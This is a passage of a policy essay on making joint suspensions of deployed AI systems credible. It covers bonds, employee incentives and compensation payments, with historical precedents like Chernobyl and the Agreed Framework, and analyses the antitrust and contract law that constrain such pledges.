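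States are harder to bond than companies. A government can refuse to be sued, and it can seize money held on its own territory. Money it keeps abroad secures its promise only until it moves the money home, which a government planning to cheat would do first. A state could also make its companies' bonds ineffective by ordering a laboratory to keep running its systems in secret and repaying whatever the laboratory forfeits.

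### Stakes other than cash

Software companies already place source code with escrow agents, who release it to customers if the vendor goes out of business. A laboratory could similarly deposit the keys that unlock its model's parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. But it could not show that it had kept no other copy. Having the agent publish the parameters if the laboratory cheats would not work as a penalty either, because it would spread the system whose dangers had led everyone to stop.

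Computing capacity is more promising. Anthropic has to pay for about $111 billion of Google's cloud services and $110 billion of Amazon's whether it uses them or not, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes. Anthropic could hand back a share of that capacity for the length of a suspension, and lose it for longer if it cheated. This would punish cheating and make it harder. But the two providers would benefit from the forfeit, so somebody else would have to decide whether it was due.

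Anthropic's founders could post their own shares as a bond. Each of the seven owns a stake worth more than $20 billion, and a founder with personal wealth at risk might resist cheating more firmly than one risking only the company's money. However, they have pledged to give away 80% of that equity, so the penalty would hardly punish them if the forfeited shares went to charity.

A company that breaks a pledge always risks its reputation, but the record suggests that this is a weak deterrent. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, in the newsletter itbb, recounts that the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month. By its listing in November it was worth about four times that. Its revenue had also soared, so nobody can say how much the broken promise hurt the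 company, but it evidently withstood any damage. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". A company that broke a pledge while its rivals were keeping theirs couldn't use that defence, so reputation might count for more in a joint suspension.

### Telling investors

Companies face a more definite penalty for false statements to investors. Under American securities law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue over a material falsehood in the prospectus, generally without proving that the company lied on purpose. The prospectus was therefore better evidence of Anthropic's training delay than the essay that presented the delay as a safety measure five weeks later.

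A prospectus is less useful for promises, because a company that states its intentions and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily lied. Anthropic's prospectus was also cautious. On Zvi's reading, the only part of the pacing plan it commits the company to unilaterally is the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had already promised.

A pledge could make better use of the same law by requiring each listed company to state in its quarterly reports which systems it had switched off and whether anyone inside had used them. A company that secretly ran a system would then also be making a false statement to its shareholders. If that led to even a 1% fall in the value of a $1.5 trillion company, shareholders would lose $15 billion, more than six times the smaller bond. Quarterly reports would come too late to shorten the detection lag, but they would provide a signed false statement that could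 be used in court.

Investors can sue only if they lose money, though, which happens only when the cheating comes to light and the share price falls. The company also pays most of the damages, so its remaining shareholders bear the loss. The threat of such lawsuits is weaker for unlisted companies, and Chinese laboratories that don't sell shares in the United States may not face it at all.

### Employees who own shares

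Employees know whether a model is running, so they are the people most likely to expose cheating. At Anthropic, they also have a lot to lose. Its roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity after the listing, or about $44 million each on average, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Holdings are uneven, and *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) put at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of that wealth still depends on the share price.

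A company's shares tend to fall when it loses its revenue, and they would probably fall if it were caught cheating. Share-based pay therefore gives staff a reason to oppose a suspension, and to keep quiet if the company breaks it. Anthropic seems aware of the first problem. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, citing Axios and Fortune, reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Candidates risk nothing by answering, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do with $44 million at stake.

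Anthropic's founders can protect a suspension from outside shareholders. The company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the directors, but all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" in a dispute over delaying a model for safety. His example was a delay of a couple of months, and taking every product offline would test the arrangement much harder.

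Staff can also undermine a suspension by leaving for a company that hasn't joined. A company could lower that risk by buying back some of its employees' shares for cash before any suspension, guaranteeing salaries while the suspension lasts, and giving each researcher safety work to move to. A company would be reluctant to pay for these steps if it never expected to carry out its pledge, so taking them would be evidence that it was serious.

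The bond can help overcome employees' reluctance to report cheating by funding a reward. If the share price fell by 10% after a revelation, the average employee would lose about $4.4 million. A reward of a tenth of the $2.325 billion bond would be about $232 million, enough to make reporting worthwhile for all but the richest employees. The pledge would have to deny the reward to anyone who took part in the cheating, because otherwise an engineer could start the model and then collect the reward for reporting it.

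## Paying others to switch off

A company that would lose by suspending its systems, even if everyone kept their word, needs a side payment to join a pledge. This is a transfer from parties that gain more from the halt. A bond would not attract such a company, because it only penalizes companies that sign the pledge and then break it.

The developer's loss is the easiest to see, because its revenue stops while it still has to pay many of its bills. Its customers lose the work the system did for them, and some have to rebuild their software around another model. The state that hosts the developer loses tax revenue and output, and its agencies may rely on the system for cyber defence.

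Unequal losses also give one side leverage. *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, a LessWrong essay on a proposed bargain between the United States and China, imagines that China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's. China could then gain an advantage by crippling everyone's computing, whether or not AI had become dangerous. A halt would also hurt some companies more than others. Google could rely on advertising income, while Anthropic has little income besides its models.

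### What makes a payment workable

Suppose a joint halt would spare company A harm worth 14 and reduce its income by 8, while sparing company B harm worth 5 and reducing its income by 9.

| | Gain | Loss | Result without a payment | Result if A pays B 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 8 | +6 | +1 |
| B | 5 | 9 | −4 | +1 |

Without a payment B refuses, the halt doesn't happen, and A loses its 6. Any transfer between 4 and 6 leaves both better off. With D for the value of the averted harm and L for lost income, as before, a payment x works if

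L(B) − D(B) < x < D(A) − L(A).

Such an x exists only if the parties' combined gains exceed their combined losses, as they do here by 19 to 17. When the losses are larger, no payment between A and B can make the halt worthwhile to both, but a government that also counts the harm to the public could still have reason to pay for it.

The sum can leave out losses to other people. If B's customers bear 3 of its loss of 9 and B ignores that part, B counts a loss of only 6 and accepts any payment above 1. A can then pay less for the halt only because B's customers bear part of the loss without compensation.

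### Inflated losses

A can't see B's accounts. If B would lose 9 by halting but claims 11, it can ask for 6, and A will just about agree. B then gains 2 and A gains nothing. If B claims 12, A refuses, and they miss a halt that would have left the pair better off by 2. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and seller each keep their valuation private, and a deal may or may not be worthwhile, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money.

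Compensation also changes what B does before a halt. Say B can spend 1 to win customers who will bring in 2 if it keeps running, and it expects a halt with a probability of 60%. Without compensation, B would expect only 0.8 from those customers and wouldn't pursue them. If a fund promises to cover whatever B loses in a halt, B gets the 2 either way, so it signs them up. This raises B's loss in a halt to 11 and total losses to 19. The halt is then worth nothing to the pair, so the promise of payment prevents the bargain it was meant to enable.

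Something similar happened with carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol. Factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when they make a common refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas. Some plants generated more of the gas when they could claim credits than when they couldn't. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

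An AI developer could deploy a risky system mainly so that others would pay to have it removed. The obvious defence is to base payments on revenue at a date before the talks began and to exclude systems launched later. Developers could then do little to inflate their claims, since an auditor can check past revenue, but fast-growing companies would be undercompensated. If a company's revenue grew 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's recently did, after two quarters the baseline would cover less than half of what the company was losing. A company that builds up real reliance on its system also risks a larger loss if it has to halt without compensation.

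### Four years of bargaining over Chernobyl

The closest precedent for paying someone to switch off a running system is Ukraine's Chernobyl nuclear plant, which still had two reactors in service in October 1995, nine years after the 1986 accident. *Ukraine drops its price to shut Chernobyl* (Reeves, 1995) reported that Ukraine had relaxed a demand for $4 billion to close them.

In December, Ukraine, the European Commission and the G-7 governments signed a memorandum on closing the Chernobyl plant by 2000. It listed $498 million in grants and $1,809 million in loans, some of which still depended on feasibility studies. The grants were for work that would not earn money, such as decommissioning, and the loans were for projects that would, such as finishing two reactors elsewhere in Ukraine to replace the lost power. According to Down To Earth's *Chernobyl impasse solved*, the total was only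 what the parties had already agreed. A source close to the talks told the magazine that the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that both sides could claim victory.

That ambiguity caused them trouble later. In 1998, Nuclear Engineering International reported that Ukraine's prime minister was refusing to close the plant until the money came, and that a colleague counted only $230 million received out of $2 billion. The energy ministry wanted to run two reactors until 2016. One of them had been shut since a fire in 1991, but the head of the state operator said it was ready and could run for another five to seven years with modest spending. Ukraine's own environment ministry saw no grounds for restarting it. Russia's atomic energy minister said the demands could be seen as "nuclear blackmail". Ukraine was bargaining with a reactor that had produced nothing for seven years, although it also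 had a fair complaint about late payment.

President Kuchma ordered the final closure on December 15, 2000, a day after parliament had urged him to wait until April. The last reactor had shut down automatically on December 6 after a steam leak, and operators restarted it on December 14, in time for the president to close it officially (Nuclear Engineering International).

That month the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved $215 million towards the $1.48 billion replacement reactors, on condition that Ukraine confirmed Chernobyl's permanent closure (Nuclear Engineering International). Most of the remaining money was not yet secured, as the anti-nuclear group WISE noted in *EBRD approves K2R4 loan*. Ukraine had already closed Chernobyl when it later fell out with the bank over the loan's terms, so it could no longer use the closure as leverage. It finished the reactors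 in 2004 without the loan.

### Other bargains of this kind

Lithuania's Ignalina plant used the same type of reactor as Chernobyl and supplied 80% of the country's electricity in the mid-1990s, according to Reeves. The European Union made closing it a condition of membership. Lithuania shut one reactor at the end of 2004 and the other at the end of 2009, and the EU provided roughly €1.8 billion in support between 1999 and 2020. In a 2008 referendum, nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep the plant running, but turnout fell just short of the required half. Lithuania closed the plant on schedule and went from exporting electricity to importing most of its supply. The money probably mattered less than membership, which was worth far more than any grant and would have been at risk if Lithuania had backed out.

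In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze its small working reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction and the plant that extracted plutonium from their fuel. In return it was to get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors by about 2003. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the reactors' budget of about $4.6 billion.

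The plutonium freeze held for eight years, while the new reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped that December. North Korea expelled the inspectors and had the old reactor running again within months, because it had mothballed the reactor rather than dismantled it. An AI developer could restart a suspended model in minutes. Using a model internally after suspending its public service would resemble the hidden enrichment, since in both cases the payer is paying to stop only the activity it can see.

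The fur seal convention of 1911 worked better. Hunters at sea were wiping out the North Pacific herds, which bred mainly on American and Russian islands. Britain, acting for Canada, and Japan agreed to stop hunting at sea. In exchange, the United States and Russia each gave 15% of the skins they took on land to Canada and another 15% to Japan, and Japan shared the catch from its own small herd. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan. The herds recovered, and the arrangement lasted until Japan left it in 1941. Its main strength was that Canada and Japan were paid out of the gains from the halt. They received more skins as the herd grew, so they had reason to want it to grow.

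Ecuador's Yasuní offer had no such source of income. In 2007 President Rafael Correa proposed leaving more than 800 million barrels of oil under a national park if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half of what he expected the oil to earn. Ecuador promised to refund contributors if it ever drilled. When Correa gave up in August 2013, the fund had received about $13 million. Governments could hope that others would pay, and they couldn't be sure that a later president would leave the oil alone. Ecuador began pumping in 2016, and in 2023 about 59% of its voters voted to stop drilling there.

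### What AI developers could offer each other

No AI company has publicly offered to pay a rival to suspend a running system. Most work on sharing AI's benefits concerns countries that have no leading laboratory. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides the options into sharing resources such as computing power, giving access to advanced systems, and giving money. It suggests making benefits conditional on compliance with safety rules, but warns that powerful states could use such conditions to coerce weaker ones. Draft international agreements make similar offers to governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes security and access to AI infrastructure as incentives to join, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes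 a scheme in which certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scher and colleagues would stop large training runs but let existing AI keep running, so customers would keep their services and need no compensation.

A company that has suspended its systems could offer its idle chips to a competitor as payment for doing the same, but the competitor could use them to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause development, with one six months behind the other. If the leader alone halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from secretly advancing would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures come from an illustrative scenario about development, not deployment. They still count against paying in chips, because a company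 could secretly use the chips for training while its public service was off.

Algorithms are a worse form of payment because nobody can take them back. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that the United States and China pause together and open their research to each other. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to algorithms and time to catch up would make the plan attractive to China, but are also the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. In the example, the payment benefits B by reducing A's lead, so a larger payment also means a larger loss for A.

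Access to an approved model seems the most promising payment in kind. If the parties judged one of Alder's older models safe, Birch could sell it under its own name during the suspension and keep part of the price. Birch would keep its customers without learning how the model works, much as Anthropic kept charging for requests that it sent to Opus 4.8. Alder could also give Birch a share of revenue from any approved model, as the sealing states shared skins. Neither arrangement works if the halt covers every model, because there would be nothing to sell.

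AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes slowing development by requiring companies to devote, for example, 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers. This avoids most of the need for payment, because the companies would give up research speed but keep earning. Suspending deployed systems takes away that income, so the case for compensation is much stronger there than in most of the pacing debate.

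### Customers

A prorated refund, like those Anthropic offered after the Fable shutdown, returns only the price of the service, which can be a small part of what a customer loses. If a firm pays $200 a month for an agent and has to hire someone to do the agent's work during a two-week shutdown, it gets back about $100.

Service credits would suit developers better than cash. The customer would receive free use after the restart, perhaps worth more than the weeks of service lost. Credits are worth something only to a customer who comes back, so they also reduce S, the value of customers who leave for good. But they are little help to a business that can't survive until the restart.

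Customers could also insure themselves. Many business policies cover the failure of a supplier, though they often exclude or limit losses from a shutdown that a government orders or a supplier chooses. A joint suspension would also require an insurer to pay every policyholder at once. A simpler policy could pay a fixed sum for each day a named model was offline. Customers could use its price as an outside estimate of how likely a suspension was, and those who kept a fallback ready could buy less cover.

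### Do trailing companies come cheap?

A company behind the frontier has fewer customers, so it loses less income in a halt. A few weeks offline also matter less to a developer that is already months behind, and its weaker model may add little to the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, where the risk of disaster depends only on how far the leading firm is ahead of progress in safety. In the restrained outcome it analyses, the leader pauses at a chosen point while the follower always races to catch up. On that reasoning, the leader need not pay the follower until the two are nearly level.

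The argument weakens when the leader switches off its products. Fudenberg and Koh's leader keeps earning from its existing models, while a suspended leader loses customers to competitors that keep operating. The trailing company may then have the most to gain by refusing to switch off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds such a case, called "Subversion", among states racing towards superintelligence. The front-runner pauses because it fears losing control of AI, and the less fearful laggard uses the pause to overtake it. That preprint also concerns development, but rivals' attempts to win over Fable's users make the commercial version easier to picture.

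The payment needed to get a trailing company to stop depends on whether the others would stop without it. Suppose Dogwood, a hypothetical holdout, would earn 2 by operating during the planned halt and values the averted harm at 1. If its refusal would cancel the halt, it should sign for any payment above 1. If the others will stop regardless, Dogwood can stay open, keep its 2, win new customers worth 12 and still get, say, half of the safety benefit. That totals 14.5, compared with 1 if it joins, so it would want more than 13.5 to sign. The others can lower that price by making the halt conditional on Dogwood's signature, but this gives Dogwood a veto, which it can use to demand nearly everything they stand to gain.

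Suspending deployed systems has one advantage over pausing training, because it limits distillation, in which trailing developers train their own models on a stronger model's answers. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, since much of China's progress comes from distillation and borrowed algorithms. Gan's 12 months are based on that estimate, so they don't confirm it. If the leaders also closed public access, trailing developers would lose their supply of answers and catching up should take longer, although they would gain customers faster.

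### Who pays, and when

The companies that gain most from the halt are the obvious ones to pay, but governments also have a reason to contribute, because much of the averted harm would have fallen on the public. The G-7 countries helped pay to close Chernobyl partly because another accident there could have spread fallout across Europe. Taxpayers might be less willing to compensate a company worth $1.5 trillion. Payments from one rival to another for staying out of the market would also invite scrutiny from competition authorities.

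Developers could build up a compensation fund from a levy on their revenue and any forfeited bonds. A 1% levy on Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue would raise about $170 million. At that quarterly rate, Anthropic's contributions would take more than 24 years to cover the $16.6 billion it would lose in a 90-day shutdown. The fund could compensate smaller companies, or cover a company's net loss from the shutdown, but it could not replace a leading developer's full revenue.

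The payment schedule should protect both sides. Ukraine closed Chernobyl before the replacement was financed, and North Korea received oil for years while allegedly pursuing a second weapons programme. An escrow agent could hold the whole payment before the halt, then release half in daily instalments and the other half at the end. If the paid party is owed 5 units for a 90-day halt and restarts its system on day 60, it keeps about 1.7 units and forfeits the rest.

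B should also repay some of the money after a successful halt, on the model of the Chernobyl split between grants and loans. A grant should cover income lost during the halt, because it can't be recovered later. Compensation for customers who leave could be a loan that B repays as they return. B would then have a motive to hide returning customers, so an auditor would have to count requests, or the contract could fix a repayment schedule in advance.

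The last instalment should also depend on whether the company has fixed what was wrong. In the early 1990s Bulgaria shut down old reactors at its Kozloduy plant after international inspectors ordered it to. According to Reeves, it restarted them a year later without correcting some of the design faults.

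## Antitrust law and other legal limits on companies' agreements to stop

Cartels pay competitors to stop selling, and their members cut their own sales on condition that competitors do the same. A joint suspension of AI systems could involve both, which is why lawyers worry about it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". The federal government, the states and customers can sue under it, and customers who win recover three times their losses.

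### Why a joint halt resembles a cartel

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them. But some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning that the court condemns them without considering the reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output (sell less).

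Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause in developing and releasing models as an output restriction. A joint suspension of running systems fits that description better, because the companies would stop selling something people already pay for. Customers would also find it easier to prove harm than with a pause in development. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a ruling in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Anyone suing over a pause in development would face the same problem, but a subscriber whose chat service had gone offline would not.

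The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called that argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In its view, Congress had decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was harmful. The defence therefore fails even under the rule of reason, which weighs only effects on competition.

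A 1990 Supreme Court case is closer to a suspension. Lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, arguing that better pay would improve representation. The Court held the boycott illegal per se. AI companies that suspended their systems would be giving up income rather than demanding more, but the case shows that a worthy purpose does not excuse competitors who withdraw a service together.

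AI companies could argue that their case is different, because the engineers objected to price competition in general, whereas a suspension could concern one kind of system that had failed a test. Felstead adds that an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause. Courts have also declined to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with.

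David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he thinks they are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. A bare promise to switch off isn't part of any project, but companies that suspended their systems while they repaired a shared flaw together would have a better claim to that protection. In the same article, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the laboratories put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence. That wording would help only if the companies actually did the joint work.

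### Which version of coordinated pausing is safest

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing. The table lists them in order of legal risk.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | None | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |
| Voluntary | Low | Each developer decides alone |
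| One shared auditor | Considerable, but defensible | The contracts are separate, but one developer's failed test stops another's work |
| Agreement among developers | Highest | Rivals contract with each other to limit supply, which may be illegal per se |

Separate contracts with a third party may not avoid the antitrust problem, although Alaga and Schuett, who noted that they were not antitrust experts, supposed that they would. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had spoken to each other, because each knew the others had received the same request. Developers that sign with an auditor only because their rivals are signing would be in a similar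 position.

In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casinos had fixed room rates by using the same pricing software. A year earlier, the appeals court that covers California had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels, though the allegations were not identical. The auditor's legal position would be strongest if its tests left little room for judgment and it alone decided when systems could restart. Alaga and Schuett themselves warn that a vote among developers on restarting could raise antitrust concerns.

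It is hard to make a pause both lawful and credible, because the features that make it credible also help to prove an illegal agreement. The commitment is itself the agreement, notices are evidence that the rivals coordinated, inspections are evidence that they policed each other, and penalties are how cartels punish members who cheat. If Birch deleted the words "from the date Alder and Cedar switch off theirs" from its pledge, its promise would be unilateral and raise little antitrust concern, but Birch would then be committed to switching off its systems even if Alder and Cedar kept theirs running.

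Antitrust damages could exceed the $2.325 billion bond that deterred cheating in the earlier example. If a 90-day joint suspension cost 10 million subscribers $30 a month each, beyond any refunds, their losses would total $900 million and tripled damages would be $2.7 billion. Plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one participant, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that a company that pays has no right to make the others contribute. A company could therefore lose more by keeping its pledge than by breaking it, and a small developer could be liable for losses caused mainly by its larger rivals.

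### Is "we stop if you stop" an invitation to collude?

An offer that nobody accepts isn't an agreement, so it doesn't violate section 1. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against it under a separate law that bans "unfair methods of competition". It has done so several times, in cases that ended in settlements rather than court rulings.

In 1993 Stone Container, which made the board used in cardboard boxes, planned to raise prices by temporarily shutting its mills and buying up its rivals' surplus stock. The FTC alleged that the company had invited its rivals to join in a price increase through public statements and private conversations, and Stone settled in 1998. Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, told analysts on a conference call that it would stop undercutting its main rival, but would resume competing on price if the rival didn't respond in kind. That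 case was settled in 2006. In 2010 the FTC settled with U-Haul over its attempts, partly on an earnings call, to get its competitor Budget to raise truck rental prices.

Like Valassis in its offer, Birch names the competitors in its pledge, says what it will do if they respond, and leaves them to reply by acting. Its purpose is different, since the three older companies wanted higher prices and Birch would be giving up revenue. The public also has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a company would switch off a dangerous system, whereas the FTC thought Valassis had told analysts more than investors needed to know.

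The FTC seems unlikely to bring a case over a safety pledge if no rival responds to it. Anthropic's June 2026 statement is legally safer than Birch's pledge because it is so vague. The risk is greater if rivals respond, because plaintiffs can then present the pledge as an offer and the responses as acceptance.

Plaintiffs have already made that argument about much weaker statements. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they allege that the heads of the rival companies entered an illegal agreement by endorsing the essay on the day it appeared. They also cite the July letter from laboratory employees (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI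 and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

The claim looks weak so far. Praising an essay isn't an agreement to restrict output, and Altman said two days later that pacing didn't mean stopping. OpenAI promised to match only one step, admitting outside evaluators, which doesn't limit what anyone sells. Matching conditional pledges would give plaintiffs much better evidence. In late October the plaintiffs were still arguing over procedure, asking the judge not to let SpaceXAI split off its part of the case and send it to arbitration (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

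### Research ventures and European law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies that do research together what the law firm Holland & Knight calls partial protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge their joint ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are liable for only actual damages rather than triple. The statute excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products the venture didn't develop, and a promise to switch off a company's own model is such an agreement. Joint work on a flaw during a suspension could qualify for protection, but the suspension itself probably wouldn't. A 2004 amendment extended the protection to organisations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that belong to them.

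Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty, its equivalent of section 1, expressly covers agreements that limit production or technical development. In 2008 the EU's highest court considered a plan by Ireland's main beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed paying those that left. The court held that a plan of this type had the purpose of restricting competition, even though the processors said they were rescuing an industry in crisis. Paying a rival AI company to switch off its system would look much the same.

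Companies can defend an agreement in Europe if it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Suspending every frontier system at once would probably fail the last condition, while suspending only agents with certain tools might meet it. A pledge must also leave each company free to be safer than the others. According to Clubic, European carmakers paid about a billion dollars in fines after agreeing not to cut emissions by more than the law required. An American exemption would not protect a company in Europe. The top antitrust official there has argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

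### Shareholders and customers

Shareholders could sue directors for giving up revenue, but they would usually lose. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, rarely overturn a decision that directors made in good faith and on proper information. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public benefit alongside shareholders' profits. Directors lose the courts' deference if they knowingly break the law, so a board that signs a joint pledge after its lawyers say it is probably illegal risks losing a shareholder suit as well as an antitrust case.

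Customers can sue for breach of contract if a company suspends a system it agreed to supply. Many business contracts excuse a supplier when events beyond its control, such as a government order, prevent it from delivering. Anthropic could have relied on such a clause when the Commerce Department forced Fable offline. A company that switched off its system to keep a promise to its rivals would find it much harder to argue that the shutdown was beyond its control.

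Throttling a service can also lead to lawsuits. In November 2026 a federal judge let customers pursue claims against Anthropic for breach of contract and misleading advertising, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. Anthropic had advertised its Max plans as offering "5x or 20x more usage" than a cheaper plan. The customers said weekly caps made this untrue, and Anthropic said the figures referred to usage per session. The judge has not decided who is right. A developer that advertised a quantity of use and then throttled it under a pledge could face similar claims.

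A developer could avoid much of its liability to customers for suspending a system by adding a clause to its contracts that states the trigger, the notice period and the refund. It would have to add the clause well in advance, because customers on long contracts could hold it to the old terms until they renewed.

### Guidance, a safe harbour or a legal duty

Government agencies could make the law clearer without changing it. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, and they stopped taking comments in May, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the update was still under way. In mid-November, antitrust experts surveyed for the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still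 asking for guidance on AI safety cooperation.

The old guidelines gave a general assurance only to collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, and one group has proposed a 25% limit for research partnerships. A joint suspension would exceed both limits, because it has to cover most of the market to work.

A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to sue. Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division in September 2026, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". He also pointed to a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covered technical warnings but not decisions about output or release dates. By that reasoning, an auditor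 could probably tell Birch that Alder's model had failed a test, but the guidance would not cover Birch's promise to switch off its own system in response. Agency guidance can influence judges, but it doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

Congress could provide firmer protection with a safe harbour, a law that shields companies meeting certain conditions. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced such a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt agreements that delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development" or testing of AI, so it would cover suspending running systems. Companies would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need its approval, so they could act within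 hours. The bill covers risks including weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure and AI that escapes human control.

Two features would limit the bill's value for conditional pledges. Once sued, companies would have to prove that they acted for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing those risks, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. Plaintiffs would answer that a joining condition exists to stop rivals from taking customers, which is a commercial purpose. The companies could reply that without the condition nobody would stop and the risk would remain. The bill doesn't settle that argument. It also requires notice of a specific risk, which companies may not be able to describe when they pledge to respond to future dangers, so they would probably have to file the notice when the trigger was met.

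The attorney general could still ask a court to block an agreement likely to increase overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) records that the Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and lists no hearings or amendments since.

A law requiring every developer to stop when a danger threshold is crossed would remove the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with each other. It would also give them a justification to offer shareholders and customers with contracts. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Companies can lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law doesn't forbid rivals from jointly petitioning the government. But they could not jointly switch off their systems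 to pressure Congress into passing it, which would resemble the Washington lawyers' boycott of the city.

### The case against a general exemption

By October 2026, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Like earlier critics, he suspects the leading companies of wanting to keep newcomers out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar objection. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, weakened the companies' case by saying that they didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express).

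Almost none of the Chamber of Commerce's experts wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a pretext to justify standards that suppress competition. Another said that even agency guidance shouldn't call for officials to weigh safety against competition, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and officials aren't qualified to do it.

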